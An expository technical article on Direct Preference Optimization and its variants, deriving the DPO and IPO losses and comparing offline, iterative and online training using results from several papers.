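# Iterative, Online and Multi-Objective Variants of Direct Preference Optimization

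## The DPO loss and the assumptions of a single offline pass

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate good example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that shaped ChatGPT and Claude. RLHF trains a second network to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. DPO replaces both steps with one loss function on stored pairs of responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO holds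 two models in memory at once, compared with four for classic RLHF.

The original form of DPO makes a single pass over preference pairs collected before training, all judged by one standard. Much of the later research changes this by sampling new pairs as the model improves or by judging responses against several standards at once, such as helpfulness and safety. Nearly all of these variants keep the DPO loss or a closely related one.

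DPO is still in use, though no longer at the forefront. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among the late-2025 models that used it. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, since most labs have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance.

### The objective behind the loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The language model is a policy $\pi(y|x)$, a probability distribution over responses $y$ to the prompt. The annotator is whatever labels the pairs, which in the original setting is a person.

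Comparisons are awkward to optimise directly, so RLHF assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the rewards determine how often one response beats another:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward advantage of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and an advantage of 3 raises it to 95%. Because the model uses only the difference between rewards, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. The DPO derivation depends on this property.

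RLHF fits a reward model $r$ to the labelled pairs by maximum likelihood and then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The second term is the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. This penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The coefficient $\beta$ weights the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the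 reference model. RLHF usually solves this optimization problem with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that generates new responses throughout training.

### Deriving the loss

The KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, and DPO exploits it. Put the KL term inside the expectation, divide by $-\beta$, and the maximisation becomes a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

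This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to one. Dividing them by their sum, the partition function $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, repairs that and leaves behind only a term $-\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

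$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds over another response by about 2.7. The formula is impractical to compute directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write.

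Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response, so the same term appears in both rewards and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a probability of preference in terms of two language models. Replace the unknown optimal policy with the trainable one, $\pi_\theta$, and write $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ for the implicit reward of a response. Ask for the parameters that make the observed labels most likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

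$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log ratio loses no generality. Under mild assumptions, any reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Such a policy exists, but a given network may not be able to represent it. The loss takes a few lines of code and four log-probabilities per pair. Two come from the frozen reference model, and Lambert advises computing them once in advance, which cuts peak memory by about half.

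### What the gradient does

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big]$$

Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair incorrectly and small when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the language model could degenerate.

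Partway through training with $\beta = 0.1$, a pair might have a log ratio of +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The policy then gives the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected response about 0.37 times. Multiplying the log ratios by $\beta$ gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.1, a margin of 0.3. The modelled probability that the chosen response wins is $\sigma(0.3)$, about 57%, and the loss is about 0.554, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when the policy and reference model were identical. The gradient weight, including $\beta$, is $0.1 \times \sigma(-0.3)$, about 0.043, down from 0.050 at the start.

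After a sizeable shift in probabilities, the pair's gradient weight is still 85% of its initial value. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two log ratios would have to differ by about 46 for the modelled preference to reach 99%. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model before the loss flattens out.

A weakness of the loss is that it depends only on the margin. Log ratios of −4 for the chosen response and −7 for the rejected one would give the same loss as in the example, though the chosen response would be about 55 times less likely than under the reference model. Lambert shows a run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses gradually fell.

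### IPO, the squared-loss sibling

If annotators always prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, the Bradley–Terry model can match that probability of 1 only with an infinite gap in reward. The closed-form policy then gives $y_2$ zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer works. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that small samples often produce this case. If people prefer a response 80% of the time, three independent comparisons will favour it unanimously about half the time, making the preference look deterministic. They argue that RLHF suffers less because its reward model underfits in practice, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

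Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), drops the hidden reward and with it the Bradley–Terry assumption. It maximises the plain probability that the policy's response beats a response from some other policy $\mu$, minus the same KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) stresses that this opponent $\mu$ is fixed. The loss is a squared error:

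$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

For the pair above, the gap between the log ratios is 3 and the target $1/(2\beta)$ is 5, so the IPO loss is 4. IPO raises the gap to 5 and lowers it if it goes higher, whereas DPO would keep raising it. With two responses, a uniform reference model and a unanimous preference, DPO drives the winner's probability to 1 at every $\beta$, while IPO brings it to $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.993 at $\beta = 0.1$.

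However, *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that IPO sets the same target for every pair in the dataset, a margin of 1/2 in implicit reward. This uniform target weakens the signal from pairs with an obvious winner and amplifies it for pairs that are nearly tied. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also tested IPO only on toy problems with at most four responses, leaving language models to later work.

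They also show, in DPO's favour, that DPO and RLHF reach the same optimal policy even when the Bradley–Terry model is false, provided that some finite reward fits the data best. A wrong preference model therefore gives both methods the same wrong target.

### What the original method holds fixed

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the research by the components of the loss, into data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property. Variants that change training over time or across objectives can be described more simply. The original method fixes the data, the reference model and the standard of preference, and each variant allows one or more of these to change.

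DPO's procedure is to sample two responses per prompt from the reference model, have people label them, and then train. Rafailov and colleagues did not quite follow it, because reusing public datasets was cheaper. Their summarisation pairs came from a different, though similarly trained, SFT model, and their dialogue pairs came from a large unidentified model. For dialogue, they fine-tuned a reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch with the model that produced the data. DPO still did well. On summarisation, with GPT-4 as judge, it beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. The models in these experiments had at most 6 billion parameters.

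A fixed dataset also fixes how often each comparison occurs, and these frequencies can greatly affect the result. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single trainable parameter. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO reached an average reward of 1.17. With fifty comparisons of the first and third responses and five of each other pair, it gave the best response the lowest probability and averaged 0.895, below the 1.0 expected from a uniformly random choice. IPO did only a little better, at 0.969. The one-parameter policy makes this an extreme case, but the imbalance alone took DPO from above the random baseline to below it. A fixed dataset can also leave out the responses that an ideal policy would give, which is a problem of coverage.

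The reference model stays frozen at the SFT model throughout training, so the loss still measures the policy's movement from its starting point even after the policy has improved. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses whichever model generated the current pairs as the reference model, so the reference changes along with the data.

The DPO derivation assumes one hidden reward $r^*$ and one label per pair. If one response is more helpful and the other is safer, the annotator has to weigh helpfulness against safety when choosing the label, and the loss cannot recover that trade-off. Multi-objective variants keep the objectives separate and combine them later, often with a weight vector that sets how much each one counts.

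### Offline, iterative, semi-online and online

Once the data can change during training, the main variable is how often it changes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures this by $s$, the number of training steps between updates to the model that generates responses.

| Regime | Steps between refreshes ($s$) | Source of the responses at a given step |
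|---|---|---|
| Offline | infinite | whatever produced the data before training |
| Iterative | one whole round over a dataset | the model as it stood at the end of the previous round |
| Semi-online | a set number, such as 5, 10 or 100 | a copy of the model at most $s-1$ updates old |
| Online | 1 | the current model |

DPO can run anywhere on this scale because its loss contains no term for how the responses were generated. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is an online reinforcement-learning method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Its theory does not clearly cover stale responses, so Lanchantin and colleagues ran it only at $s = 1$. A larger $s$ is useful in practice because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for each update.

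Papers use these terms differently. Xu and colleagues call a run of $T$ steps offline if it has one annotation phase and online if it has between two and $T$. Their two-phase summarisation run lasted 625 steps and refreshed its data once, roughly halfway through. They call this run online, but the table would classify it as iterative DPO with two rounds.

"Online" and "on-policy" mean different things, though papers often use them interchangeably. Training is online if new responses keep arriving as it runs, and an update is on-policy if its responses come from the model it is about to change. In a semi-online run with $s = 10$, only the first of every ten updates is strictly on-policy, and the tenth uses responses from a model nine updates old. An online run that reuses old pairs alongside fresh ones is also partly off-policy. An offline run that follows the original procedure, with pairs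 sampled from the SFT model that training starts from, is on-policy only for its first update.

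## Why a fixed set of pairs limits what DPO can learn

In principle, DPO should learn the same policy whichever model wrote the responses it trains on. Suppose annotators prefer one response in a pair with probability $p$. Over many labels, the average DPO loss on that pair is lowest when the policy's margin $m$ satisfies $\sigma(m) = p$. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the closed-form optimal policy satisfies this condition for every pair at once. Comparing some pairs more often gives them more weight in the total loss, but the same policy still minimises every term. The optimum is therefore the same for every source of responses, as long as the network can represent it, the labels are unlimited and every response has some chance of appearing.

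These conditions are never fully met in practice. Preferences can be cyclic, in which case no reward fits them. A network that cannot represent the optimum has to fit some pairs at the expense of others, which is how unbalanced comparisons pushed the one-parameter policy described earlier below the random baseline. Data are also always finite, so even with a perfect annotator and a very flexible network, a few thousand pairs cover only a tiny part of what a language model can write, and the sampler determines which part.

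### When the best response is rare

Suppose the best response to a prompt has probability 0.001 under the model that generates the data. A thousand pairs contain 2,000 responses, so the best one appears twice on average. The chance that it never appears is $0.999^{2000}$, or about 0.135. Even two appearances provide little evidence, because a response that beats the alternatives 80% of the time has a 36% chance of losing at least one of two comparisons. Once the model gives this response a probability of 0.02, about 40 of the next 1,000 pairs contain it, and it wins about 32 of those comparisons.

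In this example, the best response's 80% win rate corresponds to a reward advantage of about 1.39. If the other responses are all equally good and $\beta = 0.1$, the closed-form policy multiplies the best response's odds by about a million, raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.999. The ideal policy would therefore nearly always give a response that rarely appears in the data. Theorists usually measure coverage with a coefficient, such as the largest ratio between a response's probability under the ideal policy and its probability under the model that produced the data. A larger coefficient means poorer coverage, and here it is about 1,000.

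Training also causes distribution shift. As the policy changes, its responses drift away from those in the fixed dataset, so the labels carry less information about the policy's current responses.

A neural network can still raise the probability of a response it has never seen, because similar responses share features. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three responses evenly spaced along a scale, a policy whose log-odds are linear in position, and a reference model that gives each response a probability of 1/3. Suppose the data compare only the first two responses and the second wins. DPO then shifts probability up the scale, and the three probabilities might become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The chosen response has lost probability, as it did in Lambert's Olmo run, and the unseen third response has gained it. This is the right outcome if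 the third response is the best, but the same data would produce the same shift if it were the worst, because no pair includes it.

### Global and partial coverage

Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO needs much better coverage than RLHF, which samples from the policy during training. They assume that the data come from the reference model and define two conditions. Global coverage requires a finite coefficient $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

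$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

The bound must hold for every policy, including those that always give the same response, so the reference model must give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 50 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible responses, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least that large. Partial coverage requires the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, which allows a far smaller coefficient.

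Song and colleagues give a counterexample for DPO with three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero. If the first two are equally good, with a reward of zero, the best policy is the reference model itself. Suppose another policy gives the first two 0.452 each and the third 0.095. At $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward of each of the first two is −0.01, very close to the true reward, and the difference between them is zero, so the DPO loss is the same as for the best policy. But this policy gives the third response nearly a tenth of the time, and the reference model never does, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite and its value under the RLHF objective is minus infinity. Song and colleagues construct a similar failure for IPO.

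A language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero, so the infinite penalty is an artefact of the example. But even if the third response had a probability of $10^{-30}$, which would make the penalty finite, the dataset would still never contain that response.

RLHF avoids this failure because it estimates the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If the policy starts giving the third response, that response soon appears in the samples and the estimated penalty rises. The proof also assumes that the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, which keeps the final policy's KL divergence below $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail on the same example if the reward model gave the third response an infinite score. They consider the bound reasonable because practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO has no natural equivalent of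 this bound, since its implicit reward can take any value.

If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses, the shortfall from the optimum is at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for DPO and $C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for RLHF. The partial-coverage coefficient $C_{\text{KL}}$ is never larger than the global coefficient $C_{\text{glo}}$, but it can still be very large. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL bound is 20, which allows policies that strongly favour rare responses. The theorem concerns RLHF with a separate reward model, and Song and colleagues leave methods that label fresh pairs, such as online DPO, to later work.

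### HyPO: offline labels with online samples

The counterexample suggests a cheap repair: keep the offline pairs but measure the KL penalty on fresh responses. Song and colleagues call this hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). Each step computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs, samples new responses from the current policy, and uses their log ratios to estimate the gradient of the KL divergence. The update then minimises

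$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\lambda$ weights the extra penalty. The new responses need no labels, so HyPO uses neither a reward model nor further annotation, though it does have to pay for generation.

On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, win rates were higher with HyPO than with DPO, rising from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. KL divergence fell from about 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger. These are averages over three runs, and the win rates have standard deviations of up to 2.5 points, so the smaller model's gain is only suggestive. The drop in KL divergence is much clearer and is the effect the theory most directly predicts.

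Song and colleagues also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges responses, HyPO's length-corrected score was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the starting model. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversation, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on summarisation, so better control of the KL divergence explains only part of the advantage of online training.

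### Coverage that improves during training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the reference model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study how coverage changes as the sampler improves. Their algorithm, which they call on-policy DPO, is iterative DPO that uses a few large batches and keeps the original SFT model as the reference model.

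The analysis covers linear softmax policies,

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed list of numerical features and training changes only the weights $\theta$. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of the ideal policy, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. Kim and colleagues define this coefficient by comparing how much the features vary under the two policies, rather than by comparing probabilities. It is 1 at the target and can grow exponentially with distance. If the current policy is within $r_k$ of the target, a batch of $n$ pairs brings the next policy within $r_{k+1}$, where

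$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\propto\; \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

A smaller error therefore improves coverage, which makes the next batch more informative.

For example, if $C(r) = e^r$, the starting distance is 7 and the batch size makes the right-hand side $0.01\,C(r_k)$, the guaranteed distance falls to 3.3 after one round, then to 0.52, 0.13 and 0.11. An offline learner given four batches of pairs from the starting policy would reach only 1.7, and it would need about 960 batches to match the on-policy result. Most of the progress comes in the first three rounds. After that, coverage is good and the remaining error comes from noise in the labels.

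In general, the number of pairs needed to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ scales as follows, where $R$ bounds the initial distance, $C = C(R)$, and the formulas omit constants, some logarithms and the number of features:

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The offline bound is a worst case over target policies and applies to any method that learns from pairs sampled from the starting policy, including DPO. When coverage is the limiting factor, on-policy DPO needs about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ pairs. Learning from noisy labels still takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, as usual, but coverage no longer multiplies that number.

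These results rest on strong assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model must hold, and the policy class must contain the ideal policy. The annotator must choose each response with its true probability of being preferred; otherwise training converges to the annotator's preferences. The ideal policy's responses must vary along every feature, and the rewards must stay within a bounded range. Each batch must also contain at least about $C$ pairs. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that any learner starting from the base policy needs roughly this many samples, in the worst case, before it can learn at all. In the rare-response example, that means about 1,000 pairs whether or not the data are fresh. Exploration bonuses are meant to reduce this number.

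Kim and colleagues also propose a sampler that removes the dependence on coverage. It draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses. They choose that distribution by optimal experimental design, a statistical method for selecting measurements that minimise the worst uncertainty in a prediction. The designed half makes the first estimate accurate across all features, which gives the first updated policy good coverage, and a second round refines the estimate. Two rounds suffice, with batches of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ for $d$ features. The design can be computed before training, so well-chosen offline responses can provide much of the benefit of online sampling. However, the method requires solving a design problem over the possible responses to every prompt, which seems impractical for free text.

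The experiments test plain on-policy DPO. On summarisation, a 1.4-billion-parameter model improved over five rounds, with a larger reward model labelling the pairs. Over five passes on the first round's pairs, offline DPO levelled off early and then declined. This fits the theory, but the on-policy run also received five times as many labelled pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage. On general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 after successive on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3% after three offline passes over old data. On-policy training therefore moved ahead only in the second round.

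### Testing explanations for the online–offline gap

Kim and colleagues assume that every new label adds information about the true preferences. In many online systems, the labels come from a reward model trained on the same pairs that offline DPO would use, so it is less obvious why those systems should do better than offline DPO.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) compares online and offline training using the IPO loss. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled a fixed dataset in place of human annotators. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online runs first trained a smaller preference model on them, then used it to label the policy's own responses. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally produced the better policy on all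 four datasets, although the researchers tuned the offline runs more extensively. In both kinds of run, the policy eventually got worse as the KL divergence grew.

They then tested five possible causes.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data contain a wider range of responses | Train offline on every pair from an online run, in shuffled order | Little improvement on most datasets |
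| Offline responses are of poor quality | Train offline on pairs from the final online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| Policies rank pairs less accurately than preference models | Measure both as classifiers and compare accuracy with win rate | Preference models were more accurate, but a policy's accuracy did not predict its win rate |
| The contrastive loss causes the problem | Imitate the winning response instead | The gap remained on most datasets |
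| The policy is too small | Increase it to 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but remained |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Without shuffling, training on the saved pairs reproduces the online run exactly, because the same model receives the same data in the same order. Light shuffling, which made the responses slightly stale, did no harm, but heavy shuffling lost much of the benefit. The timing of the responses therefore mattered as well as their content.

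Tang and colleagues' evidence against coverage as the explanation has exceptions. Training on shuffled data nearly matched online training on Chat Arena, a dataset of comparisons between chatbots. It also matched online training when the policy was trained only to imitate winning responses, and on two of three datasets it came closer to online training as the policy grew. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap for large models than for the small ones used in most of the experiments.

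Sampling at least one response in each offline pair from the SFT model did help consistently. Pairing an SFT response with one from early in an online run worked better than pairing an early response with a late one from that run. Both datasets contain large differences in quality, but the first is closer to what the policy writes when training begins. Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is essential, but they do not say exactly how it helps.

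### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, argue that this missing mechanism needs explaining, because a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the pairs it learned from, and sampling from the policy adds none. They prove that RLHF and DPO give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum, however little data there is and however poor its coverage.

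The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* come close to these conditions. The reward model and the policy start from the same SFT checkpoint, learn from the same human preferences and differ by one linear layer. Both the offline and online runs use the DPO loss with identical settings. For each prompt, the online run samples 25 summaries and pairs the one the reward model scores highest with the one it scores lowest. Online training still did better, by 56.1% to 49.7% at 1.4 billion parameters in the version submitted to ICLR 2026.

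Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to judging being easier than generating. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If a simple rule can judge responses well, a neural network may learn that rule from relatively few comparisons, even if it could learn a much more complex one. Online training then searches for a policy that does well under the rule. In effect, it considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO has to search all possible policies.

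DPO's implicit reward has the same difficulty, although it is formally a reward model. A language model assigns probabilities one token at a time, and the right probability for a token depends on the rewards of every way the response could continue. Learning these probabilities from pairs means learning to plan, whereas an ordinary reward model only has to score the finished text. Consistent with this, Swamy and colleagues found that ordinary reward models were better than DPO's implicit reward at predicting held-out preferences and at picking the best of several summaries.

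Two further experiments removed the supposed advantage of judging summaries over writing them. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, and online training gained only about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures a summary's overlap with a human-written one. A model has to know the human-written summary to judge by this measure, and if it knows that summary, it can write it out. Online training brought no improvement in this experiment, although another pass of offline DPO brought a slight one.

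The ROUGE-L result is more convincing than the two-word summary result. Limiting summaries to two words also makes the space of possible responses far smaller, so better coverage would explain that result equally well. Using ROUGE-L changes the reward but not the length of the responses. Even so, the ROUGE-L result may show only that online training fails when the reward model is poor, which most explanations would predict. Separately, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among samples about as well as one the same size as the policy, which supports the claim that judging summaries is easy.

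### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Kim's and Swamy's accounts mostly apply to different situations. If people, a stronger model or an automatic verifier label the new responses, each round adds information, and better coverage makes that information more useful. If a reward model trained on the original pairs labels them, the new labels add no information about human preferences, so the benefit has to come from how training uses the old labels. Both accounts imply that offline training would catch up with enough data. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of this on summarisation, where the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as they varied the amount of data.

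Tang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Kim's theory. Responses from a successful online policy should cover the ideal policy well, so by Kim's analysis one batch of them should be enough to train a good policy offline. But these responses were among the worst training data that Tang and colleagues tried. Kim's theory assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a convex loss, so the order of the data doesn't matter. A real network takes only a limited number of steps from its SFT starting point.

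Another possible reason comes from Song's analysis, whose guarantee for DPO requires the data to cover the trained policy's responses as well as the ideal policy's. Pairs of only excellent responses contain no evidence against the mediocre ones that the SFT model still gives. This would also explain why including an SFT response in each pair helped. On this reading, useful data must include the policy's own mistakes as well as better responses, and online sampling keeps supplying both as the policy changes.

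Song and Swamy disagree about how much the KL penalty matters. Swamy and colleagues accept that poor control of the KL divergence contributes to the gap between offline and online training. But adding the missing penalty to DPO does not close the gap, and their offline and online experiments used the same form of regularisation.

Tang and colleagues found that a policy's accuracy at ranking pairs did not predict the quality of the text it generated. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy did predict how well it selected from text it had not generated. These findings are compatible, and together they favour using separate models to judge and generate text. If Swamy and colleagues' explanation is right, online training should have a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as extended conversations and multi-step work by AI agents, but their experiments covered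 only summarisation.

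## Iterative DPO: training in rounds

In each round of iterative DPO, the model trains on a fixed set of pairs, as in offline DPO, and then generates the responses for the next set. Because generation, labelling and training are separate steps, labelling can be slow and a team can check each batch of labels before using it.

### The loop and its choices

1. Draw prompts. They can be new in every round or the same throughout. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe the typical arrangement as splitting one pool of prompts into $T$ equal parts, one for each of $T$ rounds.
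2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the latest model. The choices are how many to sample and how random to make the sampling.
3. Label the responses. The annotator can be a person, a reward model, a program that checks answers or, in self-rewarding models, the policy itself.
4. Form pairs. Many implementations keep only the best and worst response to each prompt, but some build several pairs.
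5. Run DPO. Here a team has to decide whether to train on the latest pairs or all pairs so far, whether to continue from the last checkpoint or restart from the SFT model, and which model to use as the reference.
6. Replace the old model with the new one and return to step 1, until scores on held-out prompts stop rising.

Extra samples help mainly on hard prompts. When the annotator marks answers as right or wrong, a prompt yields a pair only if its samples include both kinds. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, six samples include a correct solution 26% of the time, and 30 samples include one 79% of the time. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), the benefit levelled off by 12 samples per prompt. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 49.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, with six samples per prompt and 51.2%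 with either 12 or 30.

Keeping old pairs gives each round more data. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, old labels are still valid evidence about the same rewards, but the responses are less like those the current policy generates. Using slightly stale responses may not matter. In the maths-agent experiments, sampling from a mixture of sources gave 51.2% on MATH, compared with 49.5% for sampling from the latest policy alone.

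Restarting from the SFT model has the drawback that even the newest responses are off-policy from the first update, because they come from a stronger model trained in an earlier round. But it also means that damage from one round's training can reach the next only through the responses, not through the weights.

### From a baseline to an open recipe

Training in rounds predates DPO. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, trace it to Anthropic's early work on Claude and Meta's Llama 2, which both collected preferences on successive models but used PPO.

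Iterative DPO first appeared as a baseline for a different method. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) extended the Cringe loss in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. This loss raises the probability of good responses and, at each token of a bad response, favours a likely alternative. They trained a model with it in two rounds and did the same with DPO. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 10,000 demonstrations. Round one used 10,000 human-labelled pairs. For round two, the resulting model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 new instructions, and a reward model picked the best and worst. They then restarted from the SFT model and trained on the old and new pairs together.

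The second round raised DPO's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 50.2% to 53.6%, averaged over three seeds. With the pairwise Cringe loss, the win rate rose from 52.0% to 54.7%. But the second round also used up to three times as many pairs as the first, so the gains could come from newer responses, more data, or both.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) ran the fairer comparison in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, giving offline and iterative DPO the same number of labels. A 13-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels in place of a human annotator. Offline DPO trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 77,000 existing pairs. The iterative run began with 25,000 of those pairs and used the other 52,000 labels on new responses over three rounds. Each new pair contained one response from the latest model and one from the initial model, similar to the pairs that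 helped in Tang and colleagues' offline tests.

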